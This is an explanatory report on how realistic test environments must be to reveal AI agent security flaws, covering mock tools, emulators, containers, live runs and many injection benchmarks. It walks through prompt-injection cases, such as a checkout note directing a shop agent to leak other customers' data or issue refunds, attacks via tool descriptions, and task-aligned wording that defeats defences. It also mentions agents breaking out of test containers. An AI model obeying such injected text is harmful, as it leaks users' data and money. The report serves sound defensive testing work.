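# Which AI agent vulnerabilities need realistic test environments

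## Agents, mock tools and levels of realism

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that it can call to read data or take actions. Companies use agents to answer customers, browse the web and write software. An attacker who can influence an agent may be able to delete a file or obtain a password, so security testers attack agents to find the weak points first. They can connect the agent to mock tools, which stand in for real tools and return prepared or simply computed answers, or to an environment with real software, accounts and access rules, which takes more work to build. Fidelity is how closely a test environment matches the deployed system in the respects that affect the result.

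### One tool call from end to end

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support agent, which can look up orders, where order 4417 is. The question goes first to the harness, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The input is one long text containing the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and a description of every tool the model may use. The model reads this text and produces more text. If it needs data, it produces a tool call, which contains the name of a tool (here, an order look-up) and the values to pass to it (here, the number 4417).

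So far nothing has happened outside the model. The harness parses the call, may check it against a list of permitted tools, and forwards it to a tool server, the program that carries it out. Many agents connect to their tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The tool server holds a credential for the shop's database, such as a password or an access token. It should check that this customer may see order 4417 before it queries the database for the record, which contains a delivery date, an address and perhaps a note that somebody typed at checkout. The server returns the record to the harness, which adds it to the model's input, and the model either calls another tool or writes its reply. An agent that can run code usually also has a sandbox, which limits the files, settings and network addresses that the code can reach.

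### Injected instructions, and whose weakness they expose

The note typed at checkout is a security problem because it reaches the model as text, just like the shop's instructions and the customer's question, and a language model has no formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDojo*, 2024). In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the chat, for instance to override the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone else, who leaves the text in something the agent will read for the user, such as an email, a web page or the checkout note.

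Suppose the note tells the agent to fetch other customers' orders and post them somewhere public. If the model obeys, it has a weakness. The surrounding software has a separate weakness if the tool server returns the orders without checking who is asking, because a customer could then get someone else's order by number in the chat, with no injection. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a paper on web agents, divides earlier research the same way, into model-side threats, such as prompt injection, and system-side threats, such as attacks that trap an agent in an endless loop.

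It helps testers to identify the deciding component, the part of the system that determines whether a given attack succeeds. If the shop's tool server checks every request properly, the server is the deciding component, and manipulating the model does much less damage. A mock order look-up that returns a prepared record has no such check, so a test with it can show that the attack worked on the model, but not whether the real server would have stopped the request.

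### Six levels of realism

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) places agent-safety evaluations on a spectrum, from static examination of past behaviour to tests in which agents act in an environment. This report divides that spectrum into six levels according to what responds to the agent's tool calls.

**Recorded logs.** These tests use records of actions that agents have already taken, so no tools run during the test. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) contains 569 records, each with a user's instruction followed by the agent's thoughts, its actions and their results. A language model reads a record, writes an analysis of the risks and labels the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. This is a sensible way to test a monitor, but it cannot show what an agent would do, because no agent acts during the test. Logs also have the limits of the environment that produced them, and 414 of the 569 records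 came from InjecAgent, a set of mock-tool tests described below.

**Emulated tools.** An emulated tool is one whose responses are written by another language model. The standard example is ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023. When the agent calls a banking tool, for instance, GPT-4 writes a plausible response, and a separate language model call then judges whether the agent behaved safely. This makes it quick to test agents with many tools. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), ToolEmu covers 311 tools, and a test takes about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox. However, nothing in the emulation enforces rules, so whether the agent gets an "access denied" message depends on what the model generates as a plausible response. Debenedetti and colleagues also point out that in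 prompt injection tests, the injected text passes through the emulator and the judge, and the attack may work on them too.

**Programmed mocks without state.** *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents with prepared tool responses and never runs a tool. It pairs each of 17 user requests with a response that has a gap where an attacker could plausibly write. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and the gap is the body of a review. The reviewer's name and the rating stay fixed because the gap has to be in a field that an attacker could modify. Filling each gap with each of 62 attacker instructions gives 1,054 test cases. Each test assumes that the agent has already made the right first call, shows it the poisoned response and checks its next action. The attack counts as a success if that action names the attacker's tool. The test doesn't cover the agent's planning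 before the poisoned response, and it has no state (stored data that one call could change and a later call could read).

**Programmed mocks with state.** AgentDojo adds stored data that its tools can read and change. Its four environments (office work, Slack, travel booking and banking) consist of Python objects such as an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, and its tools are short functions that read and write those objects. If the agent adds an appointment, a later look-up finds it. The agent has to work out which tools to call, sometimes in chains of up to 18 calls, and it sees the injected text only if one of its calls returns it. Afterwards, fixed code inspects the data to determine whether the attack achieved its goal, such as sending an email. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gave 629 security tests in the first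 version. By 2026 there were more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). However, each function receives the stored data directly, without going through a simulated sandbox, network rule or tool server with its own credential.

**Real tools in containers.** *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) runs an agent in a container, a sealed package in which software has its own files and settings. The agent has a real command line, file system, Python interpreter and browser, along with locally hosted copies of the web applications OwnCloud (files), GitLab (code) and Plane (issue tracking). When the agent deletes a file, a real operating system deletes it. The setup is less realistic in that the web applications lack the settings of any particular company's installation, and language models play the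 colleagues and customers the agent chats with.

**Live runs.** In a live run, the real platform or service executes the agent's actions on accounts the tester owns. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that automatically review code contributions on GitHub. For each test, its software creates a temporary repository, plants the attack, triggers the real review workflow, inspects the result through GitHub's interface and deletes the repository. The workflow runs on GitHub with real tokens and permissions, but the setup can still differ from a company's deployment. For Google's Gemini workflow, the researchers changed the triggering event so that contributions from outsiders would run with access to the repository's secrets. A live result therefore holds for the configuration tested, and a company with different settings needs its own run.

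Many tests combine levels, so it is safer to ask for the level of each component than for that of the whole test. InjecAgent's data-theft cases begin with a stateless mock but switch to an emulated tool halfway through, when GPT-4 writes the second response needed after the agent has fetched the private data. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which tests agents on risky third-party add-ons, gives the agent an isolated sandbox but replaces outside services with stubs that return fixed responses and record how the agent called them.

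### How real the existing benchmarks are

Most published tests fall in the middle of this range. Li and colleagues surveyed 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026, and classified 34 as sandboxed, 4 as containerized, 1 as live and 1 as emulated by a language model. They count a few related resources separately, including R-Judge, because these do not test an acting agent.

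The broad picture is probably right, but the exact numbers depend on how the survey classified each benchmark, and some of its classifications are doubtful. It lists AgentDojo as containerized in its classification but as a tool-use simulation in its comparison of benchmarks. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) marks AgentDojo as a simulated environment, and *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks it as lacking realistic tool execution. Simulation seems the better description, since AgentDojo's tools are Python functions acting on Python objects. The classification of the only "live" benchmark is also arguable, because it tests web agents in what Zhang and colleagues call a real web sandbox, which belongs with the containers under the definitions used here. The survey may also understate realism in places, since its "sandboxed" group includes a benchmark whose environment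 it elsewhere describes as real MCP servers. A tester choosing a benchmark should check what responds to the agent's tool calls and ignore the label.

The survey also concludes that more realistic benchmarks report more unsafe behaviour. Its main comparison is between unsafe rates of 50–86% in OpenAgentSafety and 23.9% in ToolEmu. This is weak evidence about realism because the two benchmarks used different tasks and models. In addition, the 50–86% range covers several agents, while 23.9% is the rate for the safest agent tested in ToolEmu.

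### Two ways for a test to be wrong

The main result of a security test is usually the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the goal as the test defines it. Tests define success differently. In InjecAgent's simpler cases, an attack succeeds if the model names a harmful tool. In AgentDojo, it succeeds if the stored data changes in the way the attacker wanted. Zhang and colleagues ran agents on a real Ubuntu system and inspected the machine after every test. In some cases, they found that the agent had refused in words although the dangerous operation had already gone through. A test that scores only the reply would have counted those cases as safe.

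A false negative is a "safe" result for an attack that works on the deployed system. In GitHub's review workflows, for example, one step downloads the code and stores an access token in a configuration file. Isbarov and colleagues examined what happens when a model obeys an injected instruction to read the token from that file. On the real machine, the model gets the token. A mock command line has no such file, so it returns nothing, and the test records a failed attack even though the model behaved the same way in both environments.

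A false positive is the opposite error, in which a test finds a vulnerability to an attack that the deployed system blocks. The same study also has examples of this. GitHub's runners can hide certain settings from the agent's commands and refuse outgoing connections, so a test using a mock that does neither will record a theft that could not have happened on the real runner.

The two error rates also need different denominators. The false-negative rate is the share of working attacks that the test misses, and the false-positive rate is the share of blocked attacks that it reports as successful. Published figures do not always follow these definitions. The survey by Li, Fung and colleagues gives ToolEmu a false-positive rate of 31.2%, but that is the share of ToolEmu's flagged failures left after human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of them. It shows how reliable the flags are, but not how often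 ToolEmu flags harmless cases.

### What realism costs

Testers don't use realistic environments for everything because these environments are laborious to build and often produce uninformative runs. Vijayvargiya and colleagues wrote 80 tasks by hand, each with a script to detect the unsafe outcome, then had GPT-4o produce variations and checked all 356 resulting tasks themselves. They report that a good detection script often took several rounds of revision, because agents kept finding unsafe routes that the script did not cover. In 35–49% of tasks, depending on the model, the agent got stuck on a login or a web page before it reached the dangerous part, so those runs don't show how it would have handled the danger. These were 2025 models, and stronger ones should get stuck less often, but a stateless mock avoids the problem by starting the agent at the dangerous part.

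Real machines are also harder to reset between tests. A Python mock can start every test with a fresh set of objects. On a real machine, if an agent switches off a service or alters a file, the change carries over and contaminates the next test's results. Zhang and colleagues therefore added restoring steps before and after each of their 819 test cases, and used a separate agent to carry out those steps and retry any that failed. They ran every case three times, which required roughly 2,450 clean starts per model.

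Containment may be the hardest part of realistic testing, because an agent under attack with real tools can do real damage, and a capable one may attack the test itself. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that when an agent's job is to find vulnerabilities, the test environment has to be more secure than the target inside it. Otherwise, breaking out of the container and reading the answers is easier than solving the task. They recommend strong isolation and canaries, which are unique, harmless markers placed where an honest agent has no reason to look, so a marker in the output reveals a breach. Testing against systems in use gives up some of this control. It can harm those systems, and because they change from week to week, a result from March may not be comparable with one from June. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a stable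 set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a smaller live set that changes with the threats.

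## How to tell how much realism a test needs

A test can reveal a flaw only if it includes the deciding component with its deployment configuration and state. The tester can mock everything else.

Software testers apply a similar idea to ordinary programs. A testing course at George Mason University lists four conditions for observing a failure: the test must reach the faulty code, the fault must put the program into an incorrect state, that state must carry through to the output, and the tester must check the incorrect part of the output. If any condition isn't met, the faulty program passes the test. An attack on an agent also depends on a sequence of steps, but the steps take place in different components, and mocks may have replaced some of those components.

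The rule mentions configuration and state because the right software with the wrong settings gives wrong results. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the context of an agent's action as the user's request, the steps taken so far, the agent's memory, the state of outside systems, the sources that have authenticated themselves, and the permissions between sources. An instruction to delete a file can be routine cleanup in one context and an attack in another. If a test runs the shop's real tool server but logs every customer in as an administrator, it will report leaks that ordinary customers could not cause.

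The timing of an attack also affects how much realism a test needs. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) covers attacks in which a malicious tool replaces a legitimate one while an agent is using a web page. The attack worked every time if the replacement happened before the agent's loop started, and had no effect if it happened after the agent's first legitimate call. A mock that loads the malicious tool at the start therefore tests only the timing that most favors the attacker.

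### Writing the attack as a chain

To apply the rule, the tester first writes the attack as a chain of conditions that must all hold. For an injected instruction, the chain usually looks like this:

1. The attacker's text reaches the agent.
2. The model follows it.
3. The agent's credential permits the action.
4. The service that receives the request accepts it.
5. The effect reaches the attacker.

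The tester then notes which component determines whether each condition holds, and marks the conditions whose component the test replaces. The test provides no evidence about the marked conditions.

The list needs adapting to the system. For email assistants, *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) includes conditions for evading the defences and for supplying the right values in the tool call. Real attacks have also grown longer, from two or three stages in the earliest incidents to five in some later ones, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026).

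The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its conditions:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each factor is the probability that a condition holds, given that all the earlier ones held.

Suppose the online shop's staff also use the agent to review orders and issue refunds. A fraudster places an order with a checkout note telling the agent to refund it. The numbers in this example are invented. The harness cuts off one note in ten when it shortens long order lists, so p₁ is 0.9. The model follows the instruction 30% of the time. The agent's credential covers refunds up to €50, and half of the attempts are within that limit. The payment service's fraud rules let through one in ten of the remaining requests, and the service then pays out immediately, so p₅ is 1.

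| Condition | Deciding component | Deployed system | Mock that approves everything | Mock without payment numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note reaches the agent | Harness | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Model follows it | Model | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Credential permits the refund | Credential | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Service accepts it | Payment service | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Money reaches the fraudster | Payment service | 1 | 1 | 1 |
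| **Attack success rate** | | **1.35%** | **30%** | **0%** |

The model behaves identically in all three columns. The first mock always shows the note and always reports that the refund went through. This sets every factor except the model's to 1, which makes the result 22 times too high, so most of the reported successes are false positives. The second mock's order records lack the payment number that the refund tool requires, so no refund can go through. This sets one factor to 0, and every attack that would have worked becomes a false negative.

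The test's output may not reveal the error. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of whether agents comply with their instructions, reports such a failure in its own sandbox. When an agent misspelled a field name in a query, the sandbox ignored the filter and returned the whole database. The sandbox also stored its records in an order that made some of them unreachable, so the agent could not go outside its permitted scope whatever it tried. The researchers found this by deliberately looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent, rather than through a failing test. They threw out 51 pilot runs and wrote a script of fifteen checks to confirm the repairs.

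### Setting a factor to 1 on purpose

Fixing a factor is legitimate if the tester does it knowingly and reports it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) examines attacks that plant text in the stored files of the agent OpenClaw and later trigger a harmful action. Planting didn't always work, so for some attacks the researchers themselves put the poisoned text into the files. This fixed the first factor at 1 and let them measure the second separately.

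In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured how much such a shortcut changes the result. They tested agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, on 50 tasks where attacks had worked especially often. In some runs they placed the agent directly on the page with the injected text, and in others the agent had to find the page itself. The attack success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 100% when it started on the page and 50% when it had to find the page. For OpenAI's Operator, with its safety checks active, the rates were 46% and 10%. Choosing tasks where attacks had worked especially often probably exaggerates the drop somewhat, because attacks on such tasks tend to succeed less often in a repeat run anyway.

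They also inspected the failures by hand and found that in 15 of the 25 failed attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent never reached the page. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 also resisted 25 attacks, but it reached the page and recognized the injection every time. The shortcut therefore distorted the result for the older agent much more than it would for the newer one. A factor that was far below 1 last year may be close to 1 now, so testers should measure it again when they change models.

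### Why the factors can't come from separate tests

Measuring each factor in its own simple test and multiplying the results works only if each test reproduces the conditions from earlier stages, because the attacks that pass one stage may differ from those that fail.

The best data on this come from a public contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). Participants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an unauthorized message. In the first phase they made about 371,000 submissions. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of these emails, and 180,000 of those escaped detection. Only 7,200 of the undetected emails triggered the tool, and 3,000 did so with entirely correct values. Roughly 0.8% of submissions therefore passed every stage (98% × 50% × 4% × 42%).

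Among the detected emails, however, 19% triggered the tool, compared with 4% of the undetected ones. The organizers see a trade-off, since wording forceful enough to make the model call the tool is also easier to detect. A tester who measured the model without the detector would find a tool-call rate of 11% across all retrieved emails, with 59% of those calls entirely correct. Multiplying these figures by the retrieval and detection rates gives about 3%, four times the actual success rate. Pooling 40 combinations of model, defence and email setting may explain part of the gap, but the multiplication would still be wrong because it treats detection and tool calls as independent.

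Estimates can also be too low. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the probability that an AI-assisted attack takes over a network domain. Multiplying the estimates for the individual phases gave 0.084, while direct evidence about the whole chain gave 0.60. The paper uses the direct figure and doesn't explain the sevenfold difference. Multiplying the probabilities of each phase is most useful for identifying which factors a test has replaced, and as a forecast the result is only as accurate as the conditional probabilities used.

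An attacker with a low success rate per attempt can still succeed by trying many times. At a rate of 1.35%, 100 independent attempts give a 74% chance of at least one success. But if the same fraud rule rejects the same refund each time, the attempts aren't independent and repeating them doesn't help. In the email contest, the teams that eventually got past a defence made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier, and 506 against a language model acting as a judge.

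### Attempt, permission and harm

A test can show that the model attempted the harmful action, that the system allowed it, or that harm followed. Showing each of these requires different parts of the system to be real.

**Attempt.** Whether an agent attempts the action an attacker wants depends on its model, and a language model's output depends only on its input. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) uses this to test a model without building the agent around it. The paper reconstructs the complete input at one moment of an agent's work, including the system prompt, history and tool descriptions, then inserts an attack and scores the output. It calls this a threat snapshot and represents a longer attack as a chain of snapshots. A stateless mock is realistic enough for this kind of test, and a mock with state is convenient when the attack takes several steps.

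The test input has to match what the deployed harness would assemble. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), 10 of 20 attacks worked when the injected text arrived with the first tool result but failed at every later position. If the shop's agent normally makes three other calls before reading a checkout note, a mock that delivers the note first will overstate the danger.

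Testers also need to define an attempt. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) counts any call that changes something and contains the attacker's account number, email address or similar identifier. AgentDojo's own check is stricter and requires the attacker's goal to be achieved in full. Wherever the looser rule could be applied, it counted every full success, as well as cases such as a transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line. The victim would care little about the subject line, so the looser rule seems better for measuring attempts. Testers still have to judge what counts. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two scoring methods gave similar rates of full success over 14,560 runs (5.6% and 5.3%), but different rates of partial compliance (2.0% and 7.3%).

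The result of a **permission** test depends on the checks outside the model: the harness's list of permitted tools, the tool server, the credential and the access rules. These must be real and have their deployed settings, but the model can be a mock. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a sandbox for browser agents that checks each request the browser sends to a website, regardless of which clicks produced it. A tester can check a rule in such a sandbox with a short script that sends the forbidden request, which takes less work than waiting for a model to obey an injection. A container is enough if the tester can run the same software with the same settings. If the check belongs to a platform that the tester cannot copy, as with GitHub's runners, the test has to be a live run.

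The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends two sandboxes, one to measure whether the agent attempts unsafe actions and one to measure whether someone can get it to bypass the rules around it.

**Harm.** To show harm, a test must also include whatever happens after the system allows the action. For the refund, money has to arrive in an account the tester controls. For stolen data, a canary has to reach a server the tester owns. Containers can show harm when the whole effect stays inside software the tester runs, as when an agent deletes a project in a local copy of GitLab. When an outside company handles the last step, the test must run live or use that company's own faithful test system. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) criticizes InjecAgent because some of its attacker goals involve financial or physical harm that even a fully compromised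 agent could not cause in the test.

In WASP, a set of attacks on web agents, the agents began to follow the attacker's instructions in 16–86% of cases, depending on the model, but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0–17%. The gap was mostly because the agents, which used models from early 2025, weren't capable enough to finish the job, not because security checks stopped them. Testers should record why each attempt failed, because more capable models will get past failures caused by a lack of skill but will still be stopped by an access rule.

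Testers should also count attempted and completed violations in the same runs. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two older open models with a tool for transferring money and a limit of $1,000 per transfer. In one group of scenarios, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation 82% of the time when the environment blocked violations, and completed one 41% of the time when the environment allowed them. Because these rates come from different runs, the gap between them cannot show what share of attempts the block stopped, though the paper treats it as evidence that blocking hides bad behaviour.

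Most published research concerns what agents attempt. Of the 78 papers on attacks and threats that *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) classified by point of failure, 54 involved failures in the agent's reasoning, 41 in its choice of action, and only 9 in execution. Some papers were counted under both reasoning and action. A company that relies on this literature will learn much more about its model than about its access rules.

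### Flaws between components

Some flaws depend on how several components work together. Suppose the shop's harness correctly checks that a customer has logged in, and the tool server correctly checks that the agent's credential may read orders. But the harness never passes the customer's identity to the server, so any customer can read any order. The result is a confused deputy, a privileged program that uses its authority for someone who lacks it. Testing either component against a mock of the other finds nothing wrong.

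The rule still works if the tester treats the connection as the deciding component and uses the real components on both ends. The tester can find risky connections by looking along the chain for neighbouring conditions that depend on different components, where the second component relies on something the first was supposed to check.

Connections between tools are hard to test because an agent can pass the output of any tool to any other. Ten tools form 45 pairs, including pairs that no developer meant to connect. *MUZZLE* (2026), a system that automatically searches for attacks on web agents, found cases in which text planted in one web application led the agent to take destructive actions in another. A test with only one application could not have shown this, however realistic that application was. Testers can reduce the number of pairs by starting with those in which an outsider can write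 to one tool and the other can do damage.

### Flaws nobody has thought of

The rule doesn't help with an unknown flaw, because the tester cannot write its chain or name its deciding component. A mock is especially weak here because it contains only what its author thought to include, so a test cannot follow any route the author overlooked. Google's *Larger Testing*, a chapter on software engineering, describes the same problem in ordinary tests, where engineers write most test data by hand and the data covers a narrow range of cases that reflects their own assumptions.

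While designing their sandbox, Meng and colleagues tried to keep an agent off Hacker News by blocking direct navigation to it. The agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result. In a mock browser without a search engine, the block would have appeared to work, and the tester would have had no reason to add a search engine unless they already suspected this route.

This is the argument for some open-ended testing on a faithful copy of the system, where people or automated attackers look for any way to cause harm rather than follow a prepared list. The copy contains things that nobody knew were relevant, such as leftover files, default settings and links to other services. Testers should build it from the deployed configuration, because a copy built from the documentation lacks anything the documentation omits. The search that produced the cross-application attacks ran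 on four working web applications and found 44 attacks, including a form of phishing aimed at agents. In their paper on benchmarking, Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that bug bounty platforms, where outsiders earn rewards for reporting flaws, already test production systems this way.

Open-ended testing is a poor way to measure risk, because its results depend on who searches and for how long, and there is no fixed set of attempts from which to calculate a success rate. Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, since tests can't show that flaws are absent. Open-ended testing is useful for discovering chains that the tester can then write down. After the DuckDuckGo case, for example, a tester knows that the browser's access rules are the deciding component and can check them after every update with a script, without using a model.

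## What mock tools reveal cheaply

Mock tools are realistic enough to test three common weaknesses. An agent may follow an injected instruction, carelessly choose a dangerous tool, or pass the wrong values to the right tool. All three show up in the model's output, so the attempted call is enough evidence. If the shop's agent tries to email one customer's address to another customer, the tester has found a weakness in the model, regardless of what a real mail server would have done.

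### Careless mistakes

An agent can do damage without an attacker. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, agents most often misuse tools by entering wrong values, such as the wrong recipient or bank account. Mocks make these errors easy to detect because the tester wrote the data and so knows the right answer. If the prepared invoice is for €40 and the agent tries to pay €400, a script will find the mistake by comparing the two numbers.

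In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used emulated tools to compare what agents know about risks with what they do. They collected 328 runs in which an agent had taken a risky action, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered, and turned each run into three tests. Models recognized the risk more than 98% of the time when they read a short description of the situation, and 60–88% of the time when they read the full record. When they had to act, starting just before the risky step, they acted safely only 5–26% of the time.

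These figures overstate how often agents make mistakes in ordinary work, because the researchers chose situations in which some agent had already failed. The differences between the three tests are more informative, because they show that a questionnaire can't replace a mock tool. The same setup also makes it easy to compare fixes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted safely in 18% of cases by default, in 55% with safety instructions in its prompt, and in 80% when the same model also reviewed each proposed action.

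Some testing software has no tools and works only with text. Microsoft's PyRIT, for example, sends hostile prompts to a model and scores the replies. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) notes that PyRIT has no built-in model of agent state, authorization or tool execution, so any role or permission in a PyRIT test exists only in the prompt. Such a test can show that a model accepts a false claim to be an administrator, but not that the system would grant administrator rights.

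### A minimal injection test

NIST, the US standards agency, builds its agent tests from hijacking scenarios, each of which combines a legitimate user task with data that tries to divert the agent to the attacker's task. For the online shop, a complete test needs six parts:

1. **A user task.** The customer asks when order 4417 will arrive. The correct answer is a date in the order record.
2. **A poisoned tool result.** The mock look-up returns the record for order 4417. Its checkout note asks the agent to look up order 4418 and email the delivery address to an outsider.
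3. **A canary.** Order 4418 belongs to an invented customer, whose street name appears nowhere else in the test.
4. **A mock email tool.** It records each call and replies that the email has gone, but sends nothing.
5. **A rule for the call log.** After the run, a script reads every call. The attack counts as a success if an outgoing email contains the canary or goes to the outsider's address.
6. **A control run.** The tester repeats the task with the same record but without the attacker's request.

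The rule checks the address as well as the canary because a search for the exact street name would miss stolen text that an agent had translated or encoded. The script also has to read the whole log. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* criticizes tests that grade only the next tool call, because the harmful call may come three steps later or use a different tool.

The control run helps the tester interpret the result:

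| Run with the attack | Control run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent emails the canary | No email, correct date | The model followed the note |
| Agent emails the canary | Agent emails the canary | The agent leaks data without an attack |
| No email, correct date | No email, correct date | The model resisted, if it read the note |
| No email, no date | No email, correct date | The attack disrupted the task, or the test case is faulty |
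| No email, no date | No email, no date | The agent can't do the task, so the test shows little |

Tests need to check whether the agent completed the user's task, because an agent can avoid an attack by ignoring information it needs. If the checkout note also contains a real request to leave the parcel with a neighbour, a model that discards the whole note will pass a test that looks only for the stolen address. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built 1,168 test cases in *SecFid* to distinguish models that treat instruction-like text as data from models that silently drop it.

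A single run proves little, because the same model may follow an attacker's note in one run and ignore it in the next. If none of 20 independent runs succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). After 300 runs without a success, the upper limit falls to 1%. Mocks make 300 runs practical, and the tester can vary the task and the wording of the attack across them.

The harness, the software that runs the agent and its tool calls, can also affect the result. The UK government maintains a version of AgentDojo, the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, with a different harness. The same attack on GPT-4o succeeded 47.7% of the time in the original and 31.4% in the UK version. Small differences between the task sets may explain part of the gap, but both versions use mock tools, so the gap didn't come from using real ones.

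### What ToolEmu's validation figure means

Testers who use emulated tools also have to judge whether a failure could happen outside the emulation. Reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu flagged, but very different false-positive rates could produce that figure.

Suppose ToolEmu flags 100 runs, 69 correctly and 31 wrongly. If the test contained 400 harmless runs, the false-positive rate is 31 out of 400, or about 8%. If it contained only 50, the rate is 62%. The validation figure is 69% in both cases, and it doesn't measure how many dangerous runs ToolEmu failed to flag.

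The 68.8% means that about one in three alarms was false, at least with the 2023 version of GPT-4 writing the tools' responses. Emulation is therefore a good way to search many tools for possible failures. The tester can then rebuild the interesting failures as programmed mocks, where a fixed rule replaces the judge.

### Stronger attacks in the same mock

The wording of an attack can change the result more than the environment does. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) compares a naive attack, which simply requests a forbidden action, with a task-aligned one, which presents the same action as a necessary step in the user's task. The tests use mock data, canaries and addresses that lead nowhere, and an attack counts as successful if the model attempts the forbidden call or reveals the canary.

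| Model | Naive request | Task-aligned request | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-large | 2.7% | 45.9% | 74 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 0% | 57.1% | 70 |
| glm-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% | 46 |

A tester who used only the naive wording would have found no problem in gemma-3-12b-it. The effect isn't universal, since one model's rate fell from 24% to 4% when the attacks were in Spanish. Also, one author wrote all the test cases, and they involve only one turn of conversation. But the increases for these three models are too large to be due to chance.

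Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found the same problem when they tested PromptArmor and their own Sanitizer in AgentDojo's Slack environment. PromptArmor uses a language model to find and remove injected text, while the Sanitizer uses one to rewrite each tool result without that text. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 8% of the time against PromptArmor and never against the Sanitizer. The researchers then retried the failed attacks, first with text disguised as harmless metadata and then with an automated attacker that knew the defence and revised its text up to ten times. The retries raised the total success rate to 75.5% against PromptArmor and 30% against the Sanitizer, using the same mock tools.

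More forceful attacks can be less effective. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that InjecAgent's "enhanced" attacks succeeded less often against GPT-4o than its basic ones (3.8% compared with 8.3%), probably because the enhanced ones look too obviously malicious.

None of these studies varied the attack and the environment together, so they can't show which matters more in general. Realism can have a large effect too, as it did when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find the poisoned page itself. But rewriting a note takes minutes, while building a realistic environment can take weeks, so if an attack fails in a mock, it makes sense to try better wording before concluding that the model is safe or the mock is too simple.

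The tester should also use the model the company will deploy. In a separate comparison of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic reports an average attack success rate of 60.3% for cheaper models suited to high-volume work, against 18.9% for flagship models. A company that tests a flagship model and then switches to a cheaper one to save money has not tested the model it is using.

### The same attack in a different place

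Most injection tests put the attack in a tool's output. An attacker who controls a tool can also put it in the tool's description, which the model reads. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) used AgentDojo to compare the two placements. They gave 13 models the same tasks and malicious text, and changed only where the text appeared.

Some models followed the attack at very different rates depending on where it appeared. Gemini 3 Flash followed it 8.8% of the time when it was in tool outputs and 74.6% when it was in tool descriptions. The reverse was true of GPT-4.1, which followed it 54.9% of the time in outputs and 6.8% in descriptions. GPT-5.4 never followed it in outputs but did so 29.4% of the time in descriptions.

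Among the 78 pairs that can be formed from the 13 models, 35 (44.9%) had one model that looked safer on tool outputs but less safe on tool descriptions. Unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so the ranking for outputs was almost useless for predicting the ranking for descriptions. However, most models had no large hidden weakness. Testing only outputs understated a model's worse rate by 9.1 percentage points on average, but Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of that average, and the median was just 1.4 points.

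The study used one main attack text, worded as a step that the agent must complete before the tool will work properly. That wording makes more sense in a tool's description than in the output of a tool that has already run, so a different text might produce a different ranking. The pattern also didn't fully hold in a small test outside AgentDojo, where Llama 3.3 70B was more vulnerable to attacks in descriptions than in outputs, the reverse of its AgentDojo result.

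Defences, too, can work less well against attacks through tool descriptions than against attacks through tool outputs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, repeating the user's request after each tool result reduced the success rate of attacks through outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through descriptions remained slightly above 50%. Hiding tools that seemed irrelevant to the task stopped both kinds of attack, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

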